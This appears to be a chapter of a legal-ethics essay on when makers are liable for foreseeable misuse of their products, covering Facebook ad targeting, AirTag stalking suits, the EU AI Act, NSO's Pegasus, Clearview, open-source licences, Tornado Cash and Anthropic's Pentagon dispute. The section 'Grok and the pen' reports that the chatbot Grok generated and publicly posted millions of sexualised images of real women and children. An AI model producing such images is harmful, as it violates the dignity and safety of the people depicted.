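Facebook's delivery system was probably neutral in the sense that it applied one formula to every advertisement. The Supreme Court gave weight to that kind of neutrality in *Taamneh*, where the platforms' software had treated a terrorist group's posts like everyone else's. But a uniform formula can still treat men and women differently if its predictions depend on traits that correlate with sex. Kozinski used "neutral" differently, asking whether the site had contributed to what made the content unlawful.

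Under that test, promoting a hateful post differs from delivering a job advertisement. Anything unlawful in the post was there when the user wrote it, and promotion spreads it without changing it. The advertisement "Lumberjacks wanted" is lawful, and if anything is unlawful, it is that women don't get to see it. The employer asked for an audience of both sexes, but Facebook's software selected the men, and so contributed materially to anything unlawful. A maker could reply, relying on *Doe*, that choosing who sees an advertisement is still publishing. But the immunity covers only information that somebody else provided, and the employer did not provide the choice of audience. *Vargas* concerned similar conduct but binds no one, so a court in California could still decide the point either way.

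Denying immunity wouldn't make every skewed audience unlawful. Showing cosmetics adverts mostly to women does little harm, and a company might justify some skew in job advertising if the alternative were to charge employers far more. It would also be unfair to say that Facebook designed its auction to keep women out of forestry. In 2019 it could plausibly say that it hadn't known about the skew. Since then it has built software that measures and reduces the skew, so where it leaves the skew in place, it does so by choice.

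Cernavskis (2026) criticises courts for ignoring the differences among algorithms and recommends that they examine the most specific tool possible. Kozinski did this in the Roommates.com case when he considered the site's questions separately from its comment box. A court taking this approach to Facebook would judge the menu, the click prediction and the bidding separately, and only for the kind of advertisement in dispute.

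## Foreseeable misuse and the duty to design more safely

A maker can advertise only innocent uses, sincerely want no others, and still know that some customers will misuse its product. If a customer uses it to stalk someone, the stalker is to blame, but the maker may be too. Makers usually argue that misuse is the user's fault alone, but under product liability law a court can also examine whether the maker should have designed the product more safely. Such a claim concerns the maker's own conduct, so the victim doesn't have to show that the maker encouraged or knowingly helped anyone.

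### What counts as a defective design

In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without that alternative. Commenters on MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) asked whether a shop would now be liable for selling a kitchen knife that someone used in an attack. Under this test it wouldn't, because nobody knows how to make a knife that cuts meat but can't cut people. The comparison doesn't hold when a maker could make a product safer and keep it useful.

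A well-known formula for how much care is reasonable comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A tug's crew accidentally set a barge adrift, and it sank with its cargo of flour while the barge owner's attendant was ashore. In the terms that Casebriefs, a site for law students, sets out, liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by its size (L):

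B < P × L

The tug's crew had set the barge adrift, but the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss for not having an attendant aboard. People may therefore have to guard against others' mistakes. Stalking, however, is a deliberate crime, and Apple argued that this difference was decisive.

### A tracker for lost keys

The AirTag, which Apple launched in April 2021, is a $29 disc about the size of a coin. Nearby Apple devices pick up its Bluetooth signal and relay its location to the owner's phone. An owner can attach one to a set of keys or hide one in a former partner's car. Apple wrote in *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) that it had designed the product to find belongings, "not to track people or another person's property".

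That description of the target use seems accurate. Unlike the sellers of stalkerware, Apple didn't advertise to jealous partners, and it built in safeguards from the start. An iPhone warns its user if an unknown AirTag is moving with it, and an AirTag away from its owner eventually makes a sound. Android users at first had to rely on the sound, then on an app to search for AirTags. They have received automatic alerts since 2023, and in May 2024 Apple and Google introduced a shared system that also covers other companies' trackers (Apple, 2024).

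According to people who sued Apple, the phone alert originally took 72 hours, and later four to eight. In more recent tests of several systems, *AirCatch* (2026) found that alerts took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. Trackers that kept changing the identity they broadcast could delay detection much longer or escape it. Stalkers can also remove an AirTag's speaker or buy an AirTag that is already silenced.

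### The ruling in Hughes v. Apple

Thirty-eight people joined a lawsuit against Apple that began in 2022. In its motion to dismiss, Apple (2023) called the case "a misplaced effort to hold Apple legally responsible for third parties' intentional misuse". It argued that the stalkers had caused the injuries and that it had no duty to protect people from wrongdoers it couldn't control. It also objected that the plaintiffs had used its safeguards as evidence against it.

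In *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria let three of the Californian plaintiffs continue their case, though he thought it "a close question". In California, the general duty of care includes not exposing people to an unreasonable risk from what others will foreseeably do. A third person's act frees the maker from liability only if the act and the injury were both unforeseeable. Chhabria considered it common sense that people would use a small, cheap tracker for stalking. The Californian rule protects makers less than Hart and Honoré's principle, which can apply even when the maker foresaw the misuse.

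Apple relied mainly on a 2018 case in which a driver using its FaceTime video-calling app had crashed into a family's car. A Californian court had ruled that Apple had no duty to design phones that prevent such accidents. Chhabria gave several reasons for treating the AirTag differently:

- Distracting a driver is incidental to what a phone does, but stalkers use the AirTag for its only function, which is tracking.
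- A duty to prevent distraction could extend to the makers of maps, radios and make-up. A duty to make trackers safer has no similar reach.
- California lets drivers use phones in some circumstances, but it forbids stalking.

Apple also asked the judge to consider the value of its whole location network, which lets parents check that a child has reached school. He declined, because the network would work just as well if Apple stopped making AirTags. He was right to focus on AirTags, for the same reason that Grokster's own software mattered more than file-sharing in general.

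The plaintiffs still had to connect their injuries to the alleged defects, not just to the sale of a tracker. John Kirkman had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife, but she found the house the day before he got his first alert. Áine O'Neill, an Irish actor in Los Angeles, got an alert only after someone had learned where she lived and worked. She never found the tag, and she gave up a television role and moved home. Another plaintiff, Roger Hembd, heard a beep and found an AirTag sewn into his son's Batman doll. Chhabria dismissed Hembd's claim, with permission to amend it, because the safeguards seemed "(roughly) to have worked".

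Once a plaintiff in California shows that a design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some other states require the plaintiff to identify a workable alternative design. California's rule is fairer to plaintiffs who don't know how the product works internally, since the maker usually has the test results and cost data.

In November 2024 Chhabria dismissed product liability claims from outside California but kept the negligence claims (Midpage, *Hughes v. Apple, Inc*, 2024). In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs represent three nationwide classes of victims. One reason was that they couldn't show that stalkers would track them again, which they had to do to get an order changing Apple's conduct (Top Class Actions, 2026). More than 30 people then sued separately. Others have followed, including an Oregon woman who says her former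 boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car (Sellers, 2026). No jury has yet decided whether the design was defective.

The plaintiffs in the new lawsuits cite Apple's internal documents. In one, quoted by MacRumors, Apple concedes that the safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". Door locks also only deter intruders, so this concession is less damaging than it sounds. Apple also acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations about its policy on unwanted tracking before shipping the product. This is more serious, because a few meetings would have taken little effort.

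### Working out the cost of an alert

Suppose a company sells a million trackers a year, and one in 1,000 ends up in the hands of a stalker. Each victim suffers harm worth $20,000 on average. All these figures are invented. The expected harm per tracker is:

P × L = 0.001 × $20,000 = $20

The company's alert takes eight hours, and its engineers could cut that to one. They estimate that the faster alert would prevent 30% of the harm, or $6 per tracker, but it would also have costs.

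| Cost of the faster alert | Per tracker |
|---|---|
| Engineering and testing | $1.00 |
| Two extra false alarms, at $1 of annoyance each | $2.00 |
| Stolen property not recovered because the alert warned the thief | $0.50 |
| Total burden | $3.50 |

The faster alert would cost $3.50 per tracker and prevent $6 of harm, so the company should add it. Over a million trackers, the company would spend $3.5 million to prevent $6 million of harm.

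The cost of a precaution should be compared with the harm it would prevent, not with all the harm the product does. If the faster alert cost $10 per tracker, it would appear to pass the formula, because $10 is less than the $20 of total harm. But the company would be spending $10 to prevent $6 of harm.

The engineers could go further and send the alert after ten minutes. If this prevented another 5% of the harm, worth $1, but caused ten more false alarms per tracker, costing $10, the company could reasonably refuse. A delay is not a defect just because a shorter one is technically possible, and Apple's lawyers could make this argument about some of the delays in the lawsuits.

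### What the formula leaves out

The answer depends on the dollar value the company assigns to fear. If the average harm were $10,000 instead of $20,000, the one-hour alert would prevent only $3 of harm per tracker, and the company could leave it out. O'Neill's moving costs and lost acting fees can be counted in dollars, but it is hard to put a figure on a month of watching the street through the blinds. A company that counts only financial losses will conclude that it needs fewer safeguards than it does.

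The probability is uncertain too. Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 reports of stalking between April 2021 and April 2024. Some may have been false alarms, and many victims probably never contacted Apple. In 2022 Apple called misuse "rare", but a company like Apple can sell so many trackers that even rare misuse could mean thousands of victims.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the burden of a safeguard and who benefits. Buyers pay a higher price and put up with false alarms, while the benefit goes to people who may never have bought anything from the company and so can't switch to a rival's tracker. Competition therefore gives the company too little incentive to protect them, which is a good reason to make it liable.

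Safeguards can burden lawful users. Apple found that people got alerts when they borrowed keys with an AirTag attached or rode in a car where a relative had left a pair of earphones. Safeguards conflict more seriously with recovering stolen property, because an alert that warns a stalking victim also warns a thief. Gruber (2022), who writes about Apple, thought AirTags could not serve both purposes. Tile, a rival, offers an anti-theft mode that hides its trackers from its own anti-stalking scan. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) describes this use as in "direct tension" with letting victims detect a tracker. Apple's choice to keep the alerts is easier to defend, because an insurer can replace a stolen bicycle but cannot undo the harm of stalking.

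A safeguard can also fail or make matters worse. Hollye Humphreys, the third plaintiff whose claim survived in 2024, ignored alerts for three days because she didn't know what an AirTag was. Removing an AirTag's battery stops the tracking but allegedly notifies the owner, who might be violent. Designers therefore have reason to consult people who work with victims, who are more likely than engineers to know how a stalker would react.

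The comparison suits products whose harm is a side effect. It doesn't suit the ethnic alert, because no modification would remove the harm and leave the product's purpose intact, so the question is whether anyone should build it at all, not which precautions to take. A maker could still get the alert to pass the comparison by assigning a high enough value to its benefit for the police.

### Intended purpose and misuse in EU law

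The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (usually the maker) intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition is close to the idea of a use plan. Because it includes sales material, a maker can't narrow the purpose in its manual while advertising something broader. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

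Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, must assess and reduce the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a provider's manual tells recruiters to read every application, but the provider knows that many will reject everyone with a low score. The provider has to plan for that, perhaps by not showing a score until the recruiter has opened the application. A customer who uses a system for a high-risk purpose that the provider didn't intend takes on the provider's duties.

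The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A provider that breaks the Act can be fined, but the Act doesn't give the people harmed a right to compensation.

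The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use when deciding this.

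The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Stalking is very different from these examples, so courts may disagree about whether deliberate crime counts. But once the victim has proved that a product is defective, the maker's liability to them isn't reduced if someone else's act also contributed to the damage, so the maker can't claim that the user alone is responsible.

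The directive covers a limited range of harm.

| Harm caused by a defect | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A stalker finds the victim and injures them | Yes |
| The victim develops a medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
| The victim is frightened but has no recognised illness | No |
| A program destroys someone's family photographs | Yes |
| A biased score costs an applicant a job or a home | Not by itself |
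| Software reveals where someone has been | Not by itself |

The directive's preamble names discrimination and infringements of privacy as harms that don't trigger liability on their own. Victims can still use equality law, or data protection law, which allows compensation for distress. But the directive's advantages, such as not having to prove carelessness, won't help most people whose only harm is that software spied on them or unfairly rejected them. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

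### Grok and the pen

A general-purpose AI system has no single intended purpose, so its maker can describe almost any harmful use as the user's idea. xAI's chatbot Grok is a test case for this defence. From late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI also operates, asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites an analysis that found the account was at one point posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

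One X user argued that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes with it. Musk replied to that post with his warning to users about illegal content. He later said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of children that Grok had made (Belanger, 2026, *Musk claims Grok made "literally zero" naked child sex images*). Even if that was true, it didn't address the complaints about images of children in underwear or of adult women.

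The comparison with a pen is right that users made the requests, and many of them knew the person in the photograph hadn't agreed, but it is otherwise poor. Someone with a pen has to be able to draw, whereas a Grok user needed only a photograph and a sentence, and xAI's software made the image. xAI could also refuse a particular request, which a pen manufacturer can't do when a customer sits down to draw. By posting the results, xAI published the images as well as making them.

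The misuse was also foreseeable. Gizmodo reported that RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, had warned in August 2025 that people could use Grok to make such images. xAI could have stopped Grok from undressing real people in photographs while still letting it edit landscapes or invent a fictional beach scene. This would have inconvenienced some lawful users, such as a swimwear shop that had its models' consent, and determined users would have found ways round it. But that burden looks small compared with 6,700 images an hour.

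xAI first restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. These changes suggest that a safer design was feasible, but they don't prove that the earlier one was legally defective. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement as proof of an earlier defect, because makers might then be afraid to improve anything. Apple's complaint about its own safeguards has some force for the same reason.

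Regulators targeted the company as well as its users. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and said that xAI appeared to be "facilitating the large-scale production" of nonconsensual intimate images. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission also opened investigations into X. In New York, the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over images of her and argued that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. xAI sued her in turn, alleging that its terms of service required her to bring any claim in Texas.

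A Dutch court went further in March 2026, ordering xAI to stop Grok from producing undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. xAI had argued that it couldn't guarantee that no user would abuse its tools. That is surely true, but a duty to take reasonable precautions doesn't require such a guarantee.

New legislation takes two approaches. The American Take It Down Act deals with images after somebody has posted them. It makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to provide a way for victims to get them removed. The EU agreement of May 2026 added a ban on certain AI systems to the AI Act, with a compliance date of 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without consent, and systems that a provider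 releases without reasonable safeguards against making them.

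## Makers who keep, give up or restrict control

Makers often say they can't control what customers do with a product after delivery, and for some products this is true. A customer can run a downloaded program for years without the maker finding out, but needs the maker's cooperation for every search of a database on the maker's own computers. Makers usually choose which of these arrangements to offer, though, and some keep more control than they admit.

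### Who operates Pegasus

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone remotely. It can collect messages, track the phone's location and switch on the microphone and camera, and it can get in without the owner tapping anything. NSO sells it to governments and says that only they operate it. In 2024 the company told a Thai court that it "does not operate or utilize its products", according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*.

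WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones. Its court filings quoted sworn testimony from people who had worked on Pegasus, NSO's spyware. A former employee of NSO's American affiliate said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install", and the system did the rest. An NSO vice-president testified that the company obtained the WhatsApp accounts that Pegasus used, and controlled the servers that infected the phones and delivered the data. WhatsApp argued that the customers' role was therefore "minimal". NSO replied that only its clients operated the system and that its employees had no access to the intelligence it gathered.

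WhatsApp picked those quotations to help its case, but NSO didn't dispute much of the technical account. Judge Phyllis Hamilton's ruling on liability, *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), describes a modified version of WhatsApp that NSO's clients used to send files that let them spy on phones. The Record's *Judge rules NSO Group is liable for spyware hacks* quotes her as saying that NSO appeared to "fully acknowledge" that this software installed Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers and retrieved protected information the same way. She held NSO liable under federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion, and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

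Intrusion laws apply to whoever gets into a computer without permission, and NSO built and maintained the way in. Its customers played a part by choosing whose phones to attack, but that doesn't excuse NSO, just as a locksmith who opens strangers' doors for a client isn't excused because the client chose the addresses.

NSO had also claimed immunity because it was acting for foreign governments. Hamilton and the Ninth Circuit both rejected this claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal, as MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules* reports. The claim was hard to reconcile with NSO's other defence, that it did nothing after the sale, because it would then have had no acts that needed immunity.

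The maker usually holds the best evidence of how much control it has. Judge Hamilton ordered NSO to produce the Pegasus code, but NSO offered only part of it, and only to Israeli citizens in Israel. She penalised the company by treating as settled the disputed claim that it had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers.

### What the verdict was worth

In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 to punish NSO, about 376 times as much. Hamilton cut the punishment to nine times the losses:

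9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), the judge explained that appeals court precedent allows a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages only for "particularly egregious" conduct. She said too few cases about unlawful surveillance of smartphones had reached the courts for her to put NSO's conduct in that category, though she thought a later court might. The compensatory and punitive damages now total about $4.4 million. That may be less than NSO received from a single customer, since WhatsApp's filings say it charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to the WhatsApp attacks.

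The injunction could cost NSO far more. It bars the company from targeting WhatsApp, reverse-engineering its code or opening new accounts, and orders NSO to delete the WhatsApp code it already has. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business". Its head of research answered "this is our business" when WhatsApp's lawyers asked him whether the company still worked on getting round WhatsApp's security.

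The injunction doesn't bind NSO's government customers, who were not parties to the case. An NSO spokesman welcomed this and told CyberScoop that they would go on using its technology. But they depend on NSO to keep it working. WhatsApp's lawyers described three methods of attack and said that each time one stopped working, NSO introduced another. If NSO obeyed the injunction, its customers' tool would stop working on WhatsApp after the next security update.

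The people whose phones NSO's customers attacked gained less from the case. Hamilton did not let the jury hear evidence that some of them were journalists or activists, and when she considered the injunction, she treated them as 1,400 people "about whom nothing is known". By the end of 2024, courts had dismissed three lawsuits by individuals, mainly because the plaintiffs or the events were foreign. An appeals court has since revived one of these, brought by journalists in El Salvador. WhatsApp was in a stronger position than the individuals because it was American and NSO had used its servers.

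NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. It argues that the injunction would also prevent the US government from using NSO's products, CyberScoop reports. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to win, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The two sides were still filing their arguments in May 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, submitted a brief supporting liability for spyware companies (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026)).

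Even a court order against a maker is difficult to enforce when its product is designed to go unnoticed. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with features that the company associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp didn't want to reveal how he had found them, because spyware companies might then learn to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request in October because the evidence wasn't "clear and convincing" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She could hardly have punished NSO based on a method that nobody could check, but her decision leaves NSO's victims to uncover activity that NSO already knows about.

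### Clearview's search engine

Clearview AI, an American company, supplies both face-matching software and the photographs it searches. The company copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and measured every face it found. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from.

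Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That compared it to Google, which also collects public pages and helps people search them. The comparison is partly fair, because Clearview didn't put the photographs online and much of what it finds is visible to anyone. But someone who searches Google for a name already knows the name, while Clearview lets a customer find out who a passer-by is from their face. A woman who let a friend post her wedding photograph in 2012 made the picture public, but she didn't agree to let any police officer with a camera identify her from it.

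The comparison also leaves out what Clearview did before any customer searched its database. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces. If Clearview broke that law, it did so when it built the database, regardless of whether an officer later used it to find a kidnapper or a demonstrator. The neutral tool defence concerns harm that users choose to do, so it does not address this complaint.

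The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois law, and Clearview settled in 2022. It agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database and, for five years, not to sell to any customer in Illinois, including the police. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police forces in other states. Clearview had enough control to shut out whole categories of customer by closing their accounts.

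A second settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, was for people whose faces were in the database. Clearview couldn't afford to pay them much, so it promised them a 23% stake in the company. At the valuation of $225 million that the parties used, the stake was worth:

0.23 × $225 million = $51.75 million

The settlement gives victims a financial interest in the practice they complained about, because they stand to receive more if Clearview earns more from searching their faces. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal didn't require the company to change what it does. The judge's alternative to the settlement was probably a verdict that Clearview couldn't pay. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing in either case.

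### Licences that permit every use

Open-source developers give up most of the control that NSO and Clearview keep, because their licences let anyone run, change and pass on the code. LeadDev's *Software freedom vs human freedom* (2020), which criticises this tradition, quotes its two main texts. Richard Stallman's definition of free software begins with "Freedom Zero", the freedom to run a program "for any purpose". The Open Source Definition forbids licences that exclude any person, group or field of activity, and its official commentary acknowledges that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

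A developer can reject the value-neutrality thesis and still have good reasons to permit every use. LeadDev presents this position as a naive belief that technology is neutral, which some developers do hold. But a large program may combine code from hundreds of projects, and if each had its own list of forbidden purposes, a hospital would need a lawyer to find out whether it could run the program. The lists would also reflect the developers' politics. One might exclude armies, another abortion clinics, and a third anyone who breaks the law, which in some countries includes dissidents. Licences also mainly restrain people who read them, so a ban on spying is likely to worry a university's legal department more than a secret police force.

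People who write ethical licences think some uses are bad enough to justify the inconvenience of restricting them. The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, forbids uses that violate human rights. Since 2022 several makers of AI models have adopted licences known as OpenRAIL, which let people copy and adapt a model but prohibit listed uses, and require anyone who passes it on to impose the same prohibitions. These lists are easier to apply than an older licence by Douglas Crockford, which said only that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Crockford often said that a large company's lawyers had asked him for an exemption from this condition as a precaution.

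Even a clearly worded licence is hard to enforce. The author has to learn of the forbidden use, which may happen inside a police station on another continent. The author, not the victim, then normally has to sue, and most volunteer authors can't afford to. Governments are the hardest users to stop. In the United States, a copyright holder can claim money from a federal agency that infringes but can't get a court order to make it stop. A new licence also doesn't apply to copies that people already received under an old one.

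In 2019, Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that it had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He took down code he had written that worked with Chef's products. Chef said it owned the copyright because he had written the code as its employee, and the code was back within hours. Ownership decided the dispute, although LeadDev calls it a moral failure of open source. Even if Vargo had owned the code, an open licence would have let somebody else repost it. But Chef could choose its customers, and protests by its employees and others led it to say it wouldn't renew the contract.

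### The deepfake developers

Widder and colleagues interviewed the deepfake project's developers to learn how people think about harm when no employer or ethics department tells them what to do. They chose the project because people widely use such software to put women's faces into pornography without their consent. They asked the developers about their work, the harms they worried about and what they thought they could do.

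The interviewees knew about the pornography, and several disliked it. They did not act, partly because the licence gave them no right to forbid a use and partly because they believed the technology would spread with or without them. They were more confident about the benefits of openness, since the public could examine the code and learn how deepfakes work.

The developers had more influence over misuse than the licence suggests. A project can refuse to answer questions from people who are making pornography, keep their examples out of its tutorials, and decline to write the feature that would reduce a week of work to one click. These measures don't stop an expert, but most people who want a fake video aren't experts and will give up if nobody helps them. The members who saw no point in a filter were thinking of users who can program.

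Eleven people from one project can't represent open-source developers in general, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher may be more thoughtful than their colleagues. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments developers find convincing than of how many are convinced. They also show that "we can't control it" can refer both to copies already in circulation, which developers in fact can't control, and to what they write next, which is their decision.

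### Code that its authors can't change

Tornado Cash pools deposits of cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. This protects people who don't want their employer to see what they spend, but it also helps thieves hide stolen funds. In 2020 its developers made it impossible for themselves to intervene by giving up the power to alter the core programs, which have run automatically on a public network ever since.

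Giving up control did more to free the software from sanctions than to protect its developers from prosecution. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions in 2022, but an appeals court ruled in 2024 that programs nobody can control aren't property that the sanctions law can block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Meanwhile, a Dutch court had sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. He argued that he couldn't prevent misuse, but the judges said he should have built in a way to do so. He appealed. In New York, a jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, so prosecutors were free to seek a second trial on those charges. The prosecution had stressed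 the parts of the service that the developers still ran, such as its website.

### Terms of use and withdrawal of service

Most commercial makers keep less control than Clearview but more than Tornado Cash. They sell to many customers under contracts that forbid certain uses, and some check who is buying. Such terms do little if the maker never looks for breaches. NSO's contracts limit Pegasus to legitimate purposes such as fighting terrorism and serious crime, but in 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist after finding that it had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials.

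Makers reply that they can't look for breaches without spying on their customers. That is sometimes true, but they can learn a lot from records they need anyway. Suppose a police unit with 50 open cases of missing children runs 20,000 searches in a week. A maker that hosts the search sees that number in its billing records. It can ask for an explanation, or require a case number for every search, without looking at any photographs.

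In September 2025 Microsoft similarly switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and opened a review. It said that it hadn't read the customer's data, but that its own business records supported parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

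Microsoft's withdrawal shows that a supplier of general computing can act against one customer. It gives less assurance that suppliers will detect misuse themselves, since an earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence of it and the company acted only after journalists investigated. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere by then. Withdrawal did not restore anyone's privacy, but it ended Microsoft's own contribution. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, that is a reason to act even when the customer can find another supplier.

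### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances from the US Defense Department that nobody would use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, which attack without a human choosing the target. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

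Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, with conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

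The government's argument is partly sound. An army that relies on software in battle needs to know that a supplier who disapproves of the operation can't switch the software off or change its answers. In a democracy, elected governments, not companies, should also decide how the country defends itself. But the argument treats different kinds of influence as the same. A contract term that both sides can read differs from a hidden power to interfere, which Anthropic denied having. Any maker that trains a model or updates a program influences what it does, so the argument would apply equally to suppliers that have no objection to surveillance. And a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, which protects its operations without punishing the supplier.

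The restriction is also a limited safeguard, because if the models run on secret military networks, the maker may be unable to see how they are used and would have to trust the customer to keep its word. The maker has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Anthropic could refuse to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, and no theory of complicity requires a company to take part in what it thinks is wrong just because it is legal.

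### Whether control brings responsibility

More control usually brings more responsibility, because a maker that runs the system can prevent harm that a maker of downloadable code can't, and because it contributes to each use instead of only to the first.

| What the maker did | What it can still do | What it can't plausibly say |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the attack for the customer (NSO) | Stop at any time | "We only sold a product" |
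| Built and hosted the database (Clearview) | Close accounts, delete faces | "Users made all the choices" |
| Rented out general computing (Microsoft) | Read its own records, end a service | "We can do nothing about one customer" |
| Published code (the deepfake project) | Refuse help, leave features out | "Nothing we do now matters" |
| Locked the code (Tornado Cash) | Change the website, but not the core programs | "We never had a choice" |

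If responsibility depended only on control at the moment of harm, though, makers would have a reason to get rid of it. Suppose a company can either host its face-matching engine or let customers download it, and expects 100 customers to abuse it, each causing $50,000 of harm. By hosting the engine and spending $1 million on checks, it could stop 80 of them:

harm prevented = 80 × $50,000 = $4 million

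A company that is liable only for abuse it could have stopped at the time will offer the download, because giving up control saves it $1 million, even though its victims lose $4 million. A court removes this incentive if it also asks whether a reasonable company would have kept control, as the Dutch judges in effect did in Pertsev's case.

Giving up control shouldn't always count against the maker. WhatsApp did so deliberately by encrypting messages so that even it can't read them. Criminals benefit from this, but Hamilton treated the resulting privacy as something of value that NSO had damaged. In the example, if lawful customers gained more than $3 million from running the engine privately on their own machines, the download would be the better choice despite the abuse. A maker that gives up control therefore needs a reason its lawful users would recognise, such as protecting their messages,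 and not just a wish to avoid lawsuits. Publishing the code for an ethnic alert would only let more police forces use it.

The opposite danger is that courts punish makers for trying to supervise their users, as one did with Prodigy before Congress passed Section 230. A comparable rule for other software could bar courts from treating a maker's checks on its customers as proof that it directed what they did. Microsoft could then review its records without fear that each review would make it liable for everything it missed. The rule would not help NSO, because WhatsApp's case rested on the break-ins, not on any attempt by NSO to supervise the governments that ordered them.
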